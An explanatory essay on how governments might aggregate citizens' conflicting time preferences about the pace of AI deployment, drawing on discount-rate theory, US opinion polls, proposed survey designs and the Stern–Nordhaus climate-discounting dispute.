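# How to combine conflicting public time preferences over the pace of AI deployment

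## What do people disagree about when they disagree about the speed of AI?

The pace of AI deployment is the speed at which developers and governments bring more capable AI systems into general use. It has become a public question because many people in the field expect systems that match or exceed human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and some expect them within a few years. Faster deployment would bring forward any benefits to medicine, economic growth and science. Waiting would give researchers time to make the systems safer, but it would also prolong diseases and dangers that the systems might have reduced.

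In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He still wants to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the deaths that a delay could cause. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. That is an upper limit on the deaths from a year's delay, since only those that AI would have prevented count. Bostrom expects systems just short of general human ability to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread.

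### Delay of what, and for how long

Development means building a more capable system, and deployment means putting it to use. Bostrom separates the choice of how quickly to build a system with general human-level ability from the choice of how long to hold it back once it is ready. He argues that a month of holding it back improves safety more than a month of slower building, because researchers can then study the actual system. He advises building quickly and pausing briefly before full release. Someone who agrees would answer "faster" to a question about development and "slower" to a question about deployment.

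In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates two dangers that a delay affects differently. Both are hazard rates, meaning the chance of a catastrophe in a given period if none has happened so far. A hazard of 1% a month, for example, adds up to about an 11% chance over a year. One danger comes from using models that already exist, and it accumulates with every month of use. The other comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Slowing down therefore prolongs the danger from use and does not by itself reduce the danger from training stronger models. A pause removes the training danger while it lasts, but existing models stay in use. In both cases, the gain has to come from the safety research that people do in the meantime.

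The length of a slowdown matters as much. Amodei favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland calls for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal and many years of slowdown. Both men would say yes if a pollster asked whether AI should slow down.

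### The vocabulary of discounting

In economics, pure time preference means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. Economists express it as an annual rate, ρ. A person or government with a ρ of 3% values a healthy year of life starting twelve months from now at about 0.97 of one starting today, even if the later year is certain to arrive.

The discount factor is the weight that results after a longer wait. For a benefit t years away it equals 1/(1+ρ)^t.

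| Pure time preference (ρ) | Weight on a benefit 10 years away | Weight on a benefit 50 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5% | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The choice of discount rate matters a great deal over half a century, but little over the delays Amodei has in mind. At 3%, a benefit two years away keeps 94% of its weight, so people who disagree about a two-year delay are unlikely to be disagreeing mainly about pure time preference.

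Governments use a broader number. The social discount rate is the annual rate at which a public body marks down future costs and benefits measured in consumption or money. At 3.5%, a benefit worth £1,000 in thirty years counts as £356 today. Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, derive the standard formula for it, the Ramsey rule, which in its simplest form reads:

social discount rate = ρ + ηg

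Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η at 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so an extra pound then counts for half as much as one now, even in a society with no impatience.

The British government's current guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), sets pure time preference at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%. The Ramsey rule then gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%. The Treasury adds 1% for catastrophic and other systemic risks, which brings the rate to 3.5%. For effects on health and life it uses 1.5%, dropping the growth term, reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. The difference matters for AI because, under these rates, a cure that arrives in 30 years keeps 64% of its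 weight, while a gain in income that arrives then keeps 36%.

A social discount rate alone also doesn't show which values produced it. Millner and Heal point out that the economist Christian Gollier arrives at nearly the same figure as the Treasury with zero pure time preference and an η of 2. There is also little evidence for choosing between such settings. *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review by Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (2026) that the Treasury commissioned, recommends changing both η and g but keeping pure time preference at 0.5%, while conceding that good empirical estimates of social preferences are scarce.

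### What moves a person's preferred date

A person's ideal launch date is the deployment date that is best by their own values and beliefs. Pure time preference is one influence on that date, and it is often hard to observe. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discount by about 33% a year on average. Macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. This gap suggests that the experiments measure a good deal besides people's settled views about the worth of later wellbeing.

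Beliefs about the benefits and dangers can matter far more. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching increases expected lifespan when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, x must be below one third. The two thresholds differ only because of a guess about what medicine could do, not because anyone's values have changed.

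People also disagree about how much safety progress a delay would allow. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge must cut the danger of the most advanced model about 57-fold. This takes at least 17 months if a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, and the rules allow 30 months for the whole of development. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, and no policy could meet the deadline. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how fast safety research can progress, not about how patient to be. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

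How long people expect to live also affects the pace they prefer. Bostrom argues that the old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. In a model by Growiec and Prettner, a selfish person with no pure time preference still multiplies next year's wellbeing by (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the perceived yearly chance of human extinction and m is the yearly chance of the person's own death, so both risks have the same effect as impatience. If the person cares about descendants as much as themselves and the population is constant, m drops out and M remains. However, *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of waiting decisions across several sciences, reports that discount rates predicted from mortality are ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals.

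Age does not determine a person's view on the speed of AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, rejects Bostrom's case for speed and worries about being killed in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. A grandmother may put her grandchildren's prospects before her own.

People also disagree about whether to count the lives of people who might never be born. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever is decided. The impersonal view also counts the good lives of people who might come to exist. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the loss would be about eight billion lives on the person-affecting view, and on the impersonal view it would also include every later generation. Very long delays can therefore be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they lower the risk of extinction. Bostrom acknowledges this, although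 his own calculations use the person-affecting view. Neither view follows from a discount rate, because someone can give full weight to the wellbeing of today's toddlers in 2090 and none to people whose existence depends on the decision.

People also disagree about which view suits a public decision. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that a person-affecting stance should not guide society's decisions. The reply was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to people not yet conceived. That is probably true of politics, but it does not answer the objection, which was about what societies ought to do.

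People who agree on everything so far can still disagree because they have different attitudes to risk. Bostrom imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. Few people would accept, even though the average outcome equals the lifespan they already have. When he adds moderate risk aversion to his model, launching immediately is best in fewer cases and the best waiting times are longer.

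The last influence is trust in whoever would manage the delay. *DealBook AGI panel* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most advanced models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Others fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) expects investment to collapse during a pause and argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. Both have little evidence, since no comparable pause has taken place. But a voter who shares wolajacy's fear may oppose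 every proposed pause while wishing that a well-run one were possible.

### Two citizens who say "slow down"

Suppose Ruth and Imran each compare launching now with launching in ten years. Both give a successful launch a value of 100 on the day it happens, and a catastrophe a value of zero. Ruth is patient and fairly calm about the danger. Imran is impatient, and he fears that an early launch would end in disaster.

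| | Ruth | Imran |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0% | 3% |
| Chance of catastrophe, launch now | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe, launch in ten years | 2% | 10% |
| Value of launching now | 90 | 60 |
| Value of launching in ten years | 98 | 0.74 × 90 ≈ 67 |

Both prefer to wait. Yet if Imran came to share Ruth's beliefs, he would compare 90 now with about 73 later and ask for an immediate launch. With Ruth's beliefs, waiting wins at any rate below about 0.9%; with Imran's, at any rate below about 4%. "Slow down" therefore puts at most an upper limit on a person's discount rate, and the limit is unknown until one knows what the person believes about the danger. (The sum leaves out the ten ordinary years before a late launch. Counting them would strengthen the case for waiting and raise both limits.)

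Asking Imran how much a benefit in ten years is worth to him would not show whether he discounts it for the delay itself or for the risks he expects in the meantime. An answer of 0.74 fits a pure time preference of 3% a year. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it fits equally well a man with no pure time preference who believes in a 2% yearly risk of extinction and a 1% yearly risk of his own death. Believing in a risk can also be a reason to take benefits early, if he thinks nobody can reduce it, or to wait, if he thinks safety work would reduce it.

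Ruth and Imran would respond differently to new evidence about the risk. If tests showed that the chance of catastrophe was already 2% and would stay there, Ruth would no longer mind which date the government chose, and Imran would want to launch at once. A government that had taken their earlier agreement to mean that both were patient would have been wrong about both.

A collective decision also needs to handle each influence differently. Evidence can change beliefs about danger and benefit, so when those beliefs clash, the sensible response is to do more testing and improve forecasts before averaging opinions. No experiment can show that a pure time preference of 3% is mistaken, so a society has to compromise on such preferences or decide that they should not count. Differences in remaining life raise a question of fairness, because a delay that suits the young may deprive the old of their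 only chance of treatment. People not yet born cannot vote, so somebody has to decide whether to represent their interests. Differing attitudes to risk raise the question of whether a majority may put the lives of a more cautious minority at risk. Governments can act most directly on distrust, by changing the terms of the delay. For example, they can set a fixed end date or appoint inspectors independent of both the companies and the ministry.

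## What do citizens say about the pace, and what do their answers show?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% said AI in the US was developing too fast and 8% said too slow. Another 27% chose "about right", according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and does not let volunteers sign up, so the result deserves more trust than most online polls.

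Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a larger sample, 5,119 adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February. When asked about the pace of AI's advance, 63% said it was too quick, 2% too slow and 19% about right, while 16% chose the "not sure" option. In the AP-NORC poll, the three main answers account for almost everyone. Some of the 27% who chose "about right" in that poll may therefore have had no firm view, although opinion could also have shifted in the seven months between the polls.

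Other pollsters get similar results. In YouGov's poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% answered "too fast" and 2% "too slow" (YouGov, 2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports about 60% and 6% among registered voters.

Majorities in both parties say the pace is too fast, but the Democratic majority is larger. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast", a gap of 22 points. When YouGov asked at the end of May, the gap was only five points, 71% to 66%. The parties may have moved further apart over the summer, but the two organisations use different panels, so the wider gap may not reflect a real change in opinion.

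### Age

Older people are not the keenest on speed, although they would be if people worked out their ideal launch dates from their own life expectancy, as Bostrom's argument suggests they might. In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), between 61% and 65% of every age group answered "too quickly". Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that people aged 65 and over are the most likely to think AI is advancing too quickly, at 79%. Fox News also found more of this worry among over-65s than among under-30s, but in September the Associated Press found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. The safest conclusion is that age makes little difference, and that nobody has yet found a large group of elderly Americans who want AI to move faster.

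Young adults expect worse from AI than older adults do. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s predicted a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 35% of over-65s, who were more often unsure. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Yet Pew's under-30s were no more likely than over-65s to say AI is moving too fast. Expecting harm is a different attitude from wanting delay, so a poll about one is a poor guide to the other.

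All of these respondents are American, but a few companies release AI to the whole world. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they felt more concerned or more excited about AI. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey. The median across all the countries was about a third, and in South Korea it was 16%. Pew's question was about mood rather than pace, but the differences are enough reason not to assume that the American figures represent the world.

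### Stop, slow down, or wait until it is safe

The answer "too fast" doesn't show what people would like done. Several pollsters have offered more definite choices. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) describes a December 2025 question that asked registered voters to choose between caution and competition with China. The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which covered 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it in October 2025.

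| What people were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What US AI companies should do (four options) | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% careful, 20% rapid | Balara |
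| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | nearly three quarters support | Bryson Gillette |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two thirds support | Bryson Gillette |
| Whether anyone should ever build superhuman AI | 30% never | Bryson Gillette |

Support for slowing or stopping AI ranges from 30% to 86%, depending on how strict the proposed measure is and what else the question mentions. When people have to choose between the two, more choose slowing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same in September. When people can approve each policy separately, many approve both. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the majorities for slow development and for an immediate pause are large enough that at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Amodei and Lifland treat these as rival policies, but a government could use the same survey to claim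 a mandate for either.

Opposition is stronger when the question is about the most powerful systems. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Someone who opposes it today could still accept it later, though. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or built only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Since 30% chose never, about a third of all respondents wanted it built only after that confirmation.

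It is hard to derive a launch date from the condition "until safety is proven", because meeting it could take two years or sixty. If the answer is taken literally, people who chose it would accept any delay, which would mean they saw no harm in waiting. More likely, they did not think about the length of the wait, because the question did not mention one. In the same survey, 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, but supporting a pause did not require them to decide how many years they would delay those cures.

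The funder's interest is also a reason for some caution. Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits. This made respondents better informed than the average voter, but their answers no longer represent what the average voter thinks.

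### What "too fast" may mean

People have many reasons to want a slower pace, and most have nothing to do with patience. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A ten-year delay would probably let him reach retirement first, so he has a reason to want one regardless of his discount rate or his views on alignment.

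Many others share his worry. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, however, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI doing it. A pause on training would do little to address the concern of the 52%, because existing models would stay in use.

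Some people may simply be surprised by the pace. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected (reported in an earlier release also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That answer compares the pace with what they had predicted, so even someone delighted by the pace could give it.

Others may distrust the people in charge. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

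Changes in these attitudes over time also suggest that beliefs matter more than patience. Pew has repeatedly asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited or more concerned. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after ChatGPT's release, the share mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. A seventh of adults probably did not become more patient in eight months, but they could have learned something about AI, or thought they had.

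### How researchers measure time preference

Economists usually measure impatience by asking people to choose between sums of money, such as £100 today or £120 in a year. If you take the £100, the next offer for waiting is higher, perhaps £140, and if you choose to wait, it is lower. After a few rounds, they know roughly which later sum you value as much as £100 today. If that sum is £133, you discount money by 33% a year, about the average in the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite.

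Money is an imperfect stand-in for wellbeing, so choices between money now and money later make people look more impatient than they are. Someone with an overdue electricity bill will take £100 now however much they care about next year. Someone who expects a large pay rise will have less use for extra money later, which is the ηg term of the Ramsey rule and not pure time preference. People may also take the earlier money because they doubt the researcher will pay later.

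The largest study of this kind is the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) describes and reuses its data, which cover about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey measured patience in two ways. Respondents answered a general question about how willing they were to give up something beneficial today in order to benefit more later. They also made five linked choices between a payment today and a payment in a year, which sorted them into 32 groups. The payments were hypothetical, but Falk's team checked the questions against experiments with real payments.

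Falk and colleagues found that patience varied a good deal between countries, with Sweden and the Netherlands among the most patient, and varied even more between people in the same country. Combining national averages would therefore hide most of the disagreement.

The survey produces an index of patience running from about −1.3 to 2.8. To convert this index into discount rates, Dong and colleagues rescaled it so that its extremes matched those in a survey of some 200 economists. They arrive at an average pure time preference of 3.1% for men and 3.3% for women. People came out more impatient when Dong and colleagues weighted countries by population in this step, and less impatient when they used only Western Europe and North America. Although the public's answers determine who counts as more patient than whom, the economists' answers determine whether the average is near 3% or near 1%, so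 a claim that "the public discounts at 3%" would mostly reflect the opinion of economists.

The rankings can still be compared with opinions on AI. Dong and colleagues find that pure time preference is flat between the ages of 15 and 65 and higher after that, which means over-65s are the least patient. If "too fast" were a sign of patience, they should be the least likely to choose it, but polls by YouGov and Fox News found them the most likely. Fox News also found that women were more likely than men to think AI was moving too quickly, although men and women have almost the same time preference. They differ more in their attitude to risk, with men less averse to it. The comparison is rough, since one survey is global and the others American, but it suggests that caution about danger explains the answers better than patience does.

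### Lives now against lives later

Choices about money show how people treat their own future, but deciding when to deploy AI is more like choosing between public programmes that save different people at different times. A few researchers have asked people about choices of this second kind.

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked 3,000 households to choose between a programme that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years. The first answer implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year and the second about 3.9%. At a constant 7.4%, saving one person today would be worth as much as saving 1,296 people (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) in 100 years. Most people evidently do not apply a constant rate,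 and treat the difference between 25 and 100 years as much smaller than a constant rate would imply.

These values for future lives look very low. Shane Frederick disputed that reading in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), arguing that the results depended heavily on how researchers asked the question. When he asked people to compare one death next year with one death in a hundred years, most judged them equally bad, which implies a discount rate of zero.

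One explanation could reconcile the two results. People choosing between programmes that save lives now or later may assume that better medicine will save the later victims anyway. Choosing the present programme is then sensible even for someone who values all lives equally. Frederick's question rules out that assumption because both people die, so on this reading it comes closer to measuring pure time preference. But respondents judge what is fair without having to give anything up, so they may also give the answer that seems respectable. Neither study establishes the public's discount rate, but together they are good evidence that a government could get almost any rate it wanted by choosing the wording of the question.

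### Private impatience and public choice

People can consistently have different time preferences for themselves and for their country. A woman who would take £100 today over £130 next year, because her car needs repairs, may still want her government to slow AI deployment for the sake of her grandchildren. The chance that she will die before next year is also a good reason for her to take the money now, but it is a much weaker reason for her country to deploy AI quickly.

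Pollsters get different answers when they ask people about society than when they ask about themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 31% expected one on themselves. These are beliefs about AI's effects, not time preferences, so they do not measure how far private and public impatience diverge. However, the gap shows that a question about "you" cannot replace a question about "the country". A pollster who wants to know what pace people think is right for everyone has to ask them to choose on everyone's behalf.

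### Why "too fast" cannot yield a discount rate

To calculate a discount rate, a researcher needs to know what someone would give up, for how long, and in return for what. The standard question about pace provides none of these. The answer "too fast" does not specify by how much, so it could come from someone who wants new models every six months instead of every three, or from someone who wants none before 2050. The question also omits any drawback of going slower. Fox News's question about China includes one, but it concerns national advantage, and a voter may reject a race with China without having considered how long sick people should wait.

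The missing information can change the result severalfold. Suppose a woman would accept a delay of at most five years to make a launch safer, and believes the delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If she values the outcomes as Ruth and Imran did, she is indifferent between 90 today and 95 in five years, so her pure time preference is about 1.1% a year. If she instead believed the chance would fall from 20% to 5%, the same answer would imply about 3.5% a year.

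### A survey that could separate the two

A better survey would tell people what risk to assume and then vary the delay. In the simplest version, every respondent reads that launching now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and launching later carries a 5% chance. The pollster then asks whether they would wait one year, two years, five years and so on, until they refuse.

| Longest delay the person accepts | Implied pure time preference |
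|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6% |
| 2 years | 2.7% |
| 5 years | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 0.5% |

These rates come from the same sum as before, so they share its simplifications. Someone who dislikes risk will accept a longer wait than the sum predicts, and so will look more patient than they are. The pollster therefore needs a second set of questions that involve no delay, such as a choice between a modest benefit that is certain and a larger one that might end in disaster. A third set should involve no danger, such as a choice between a cure that is certain to reach some patients now and the same cure certain to reach more patients in ten years. Asking about strangers of the same age keeps the respondent's own life expectancy from affecting the answer.

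Researchers could run the main part as a conjoint experiment, in which each person compares several pairs of imaginary policies. A computer randomly sets the length of delay, the danger and the size of the benefit for each policy. Because long delays then appear as often with high danger as with low danger, researchers can work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

The hardest part would be getting people to accept the assumptions. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone will not be reassured by a questionnaire that puts the chance at 5%. So the pollster should also ask for people's own estimates, and check whether the most frightened respondents still choose differently from the others when everyone is given the same figures. If they do, their own beliefs are affecting their answers and the rates in the table are wrong.

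None of the results above comes from a survey of this kind, and it is not clear that anyone has run one on AI. The closest is an August 2025 questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs people before asking for their views. Respondents read, for example, that some experts fear AI systems could escape human control and cause massive harm, and then read what other experts think of those fears. A shared briefing reduces differences in what people know, but they can still disagree widely about how likely a disaster is.

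Frederick's objection would also apply to the better survey. A pollster could guard against it by asking half the respondents to choose between programmes and the other half to compare outcomes. If the two halves produced rates of 4% and 0%, the pollster should report that range rather than the 2% midpoint.

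## What did the dispute over climate discounting establish?

Surveys have not established the public's discount rate, but governments need one whenever they compare costs today with benefits decades away. Economists have argued about that choice most openly in climate policy. In October 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, then head of the Government Economic Service. Stern concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, and perhaps 20%, and called for immediate deep cuts in emissions.

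In most earlier economic models, the best policy was to make modest emissions cuts at first and sharper ones later. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of those models, called this pattern the climate-policy ramp in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006). He accepted that emissions should fall and carbon should have a price, but objected to the speed of the cuts Stern proposed, which he traced to Stern's discount rate.

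### Two rates and what they imply

*Debating Climate Economics* puts Stern's discount rate at 1.4%, far below the rates in traditional climate models. Nordhaus soon settled on about 5.5%. Both figures come from the Ramsey rule.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| How fast extra consumption loses value (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | about 2% |
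| Social discount rate (ρ + ηg) | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

At Stern's rate, a government should be willing to spend up to $249 billion now to prevent that damage, but at Nordhaus's rate it should spend no more than $4.7 billion.

Pure time preference explains only about a third of the gap between the rates (1.4 of 4.1 percentage points), though people often describe the dispute as one about impatience. If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's ρ and kept everything else, his rate would have been 2.8% and he would have valued the damage at $63 billion. If he had kept his own ρ and adopted Nordhaus's η and growth rate, he would have valued it at $18 billion. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* explains that Stern's ρ of 0.1% represents a yearly chance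 that humanity dies out for reasons unconnected with climate policy, rather than impatience.

Nordhaus ran his own climate model three times to see how much the discount rate affected the recommendations. He was still using a pure time preference of 3%, declining slowly to about 1% over 300 years, and an η of 1 at the time.

| Model run | ρ | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
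| Nordhaus's usual settings | 3%, declining | 1 | $17 |
| Stern's pure time preference | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's pure time preference, higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

In the first run, the best policy cut emissions by 6% in 2005 and 14% in 2050. In the second, it cut them by 50% as early as 2015. So the change in ρ alone turned a gradual policy into an urgent one. (Stern's own figure was higher still, at $311 a ton, but he used a different model.)

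The third run is the most instructive because, with almost no impatience, it produces almost the same policy as the first. Nordhaus chose an η of 2.25 so that the model would match the growth, saving and returns on capital that economists observe. With η that high, extra money for people in 2100 does little good, since they will be much richer than people today. Someone who rejects all pure time preference can therefore still favour a gentle start if they care a good deal about inequality and expect growth to continue.

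Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor had a good reply, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote. A high η has consequences for the present too. With η at 3, transferring money from a rich person to someone with a fifth of their resources is worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money is lost on the way. The permissible loss is still about 97% at 2.25, and 80% at Stern's value of 1. To be consistent, economists who use a high η to argue against costly climate policy should support enormous transfers to the poor today, but few do. This does not show that η should be 1, but it does mean that nobody can pick a value for climate policy and ignore what it implies for other policies.

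Nordhaus also objected to the consequences of a rate near zero. In one of Stern's more severe scenarios, average losses are under 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. Stern's method converts these into a loss of 14.4% "now and forever", because it gives nearly full weight to the centuries after 2200. Nordhaus then imagined scientists finding a flaw in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200. Stern's method would justify giving up about 15% of a year's world consumption, some $7 trillion, to remove it.

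That result does look absurd, but partly because it assumes that anyone could predict so small a loss two centuries ahead. A person can give full weight to people in 2200 while giving very little to a forecast about them. The example is therefore a better reason to distrust precise long-range forecasts than to care less about future generations.

### The argument for observed rates

In 1996, Kenneth Arrow and five other economists wrote a chapter on discounting for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific advisory body. They gave the two camps the names that economists still use. Under the descriptive approach, a government bases its discount rate on what people and markets do. Under the prescriptive approach, it starts from an ethical judgement about how to treat people who live at different times. Nordhaus is the best-known defender of the descriptive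 approach, and Stern of the prescriptive approach.

The descriptive argument begins with opportunity cost, meaning the return the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on cutting emissions, which prevents $4 billion of damage a century from now, a return of 1.4% a year. If it could invest the same money at 5.5%, it could leave people at that time $211 billion, so the argument concludes that they would be better off with the investment.

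They would have no reason to if the $211 billion were really going to reach them. But for that to happen, someone would have to set up the fund, and every government for a hundred years would have to leave it alone. The usual test in cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners could compensate the losers in theory, and Millner and Heal point out that the necessary transfers are almost always infeasible. The private return also overstates what society gains if the investment adds to pollution. For example, a factory may earn its owners 5.5% while damaging the climate for everyone else. To correct for this, the government needs to know the right carbon tax, which it can't learn from market prices.

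It is also unclear which return to use. The 5.5% resembles the return on risky investments, which partly compensates investors for bearing risk. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-protected British government bonds, which carry little risk, paid about 2% a year above inflation in June 2026. Part of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus therefore depends on how risky climate policy is, which has little to do with fairness to later generations.

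The opportunity cost argument still holds after these replies, but in a weaker form. Millner and Heal show that when markets work perfectly, any small project that makes a profit at market prices is worth doing, whatever the government's values, because the government can trade the proceeds for things it values more. A project that makes a loss at those prices may still be worth doing. The market rate is therefore useful information about a policy's cost, but it isn't enough on its own to rule the policy out.

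Defenders of observed rates also argue that a government that discounts at a much lower rate fails to respect its citizens, because it overrides their decisions about how much to save and borrow. Millner and Heal answer with an argument from the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy. A woman of 70 may care a great deal about how much she saved at 30, but she can no longer change it, so her view at 70 never affects a market price. Under plausible assumptions, the savings that economists observe come from the most impatient of the plans that would be efficient for her over her life. A government that also counted her view at 70 would use a lower rate and still respect her preferences.

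Market prices also depend on beliefs, which may be false. Millner and Heal cite research finding that American farmland prices respond more strongly to climate forecasts in counties where more people believe global warming is happening. A government that used land prices in a sceptical county to measure residents' concern for the future would confuse their beliefs about warming with their time preferences.

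Another objection is that officials who choose ρ by moral reasoning impose their own morality on everyone else. Millner and Heal accept this charge of paternalism as accurate, "if somewhat lacking in nuance". Using market prices also requires a moral judgement, because somebody has to decide how to weigh some people's gains against others' losses, and whether prices measure either fairly. Correcting citizens' factual mistakes is less paternalistic, but evidence cannot correct ρ, so the charge still applies to choosing it.

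In *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963), the economist Stephen Marglin took as an axiom that a democratic government reflects the preferences of present citizens only. If he is right, unborn people matter to policy only as far as living people care about them. But Marglin did not conclude that governments should copy the market rate. A citizen may refuse to save more for posterity on their own, since one person's sacrifice makes little difference, and yet vote for a law that makes everybody save more. Even if only their preferences count, present citizens can therefore want a lower discount rate for public decisions than they use in private ones.

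### The argument for an ethical rate

The prescriptive argument starts from the fact that people who will live with the climate of 2120 cannot take part in today's markets. The natural reply is that their parents and grandparents act for them by saving and leaving bequests. Millner and Heal test this reply in the most favourable case, where every generation cares about whatever its children care about. Suppose each generation gives its children's wellbeing half the weight of its own. If a planner counts only the parents' preferences, the children's consumption gets a weight of 0.5. If she also counts the children in their own right, even at a tenth of the parents' weight, the total rises to 0.6. Giving future people any independent weight therefore makes society more patient than its present members, even if those members care about their children.

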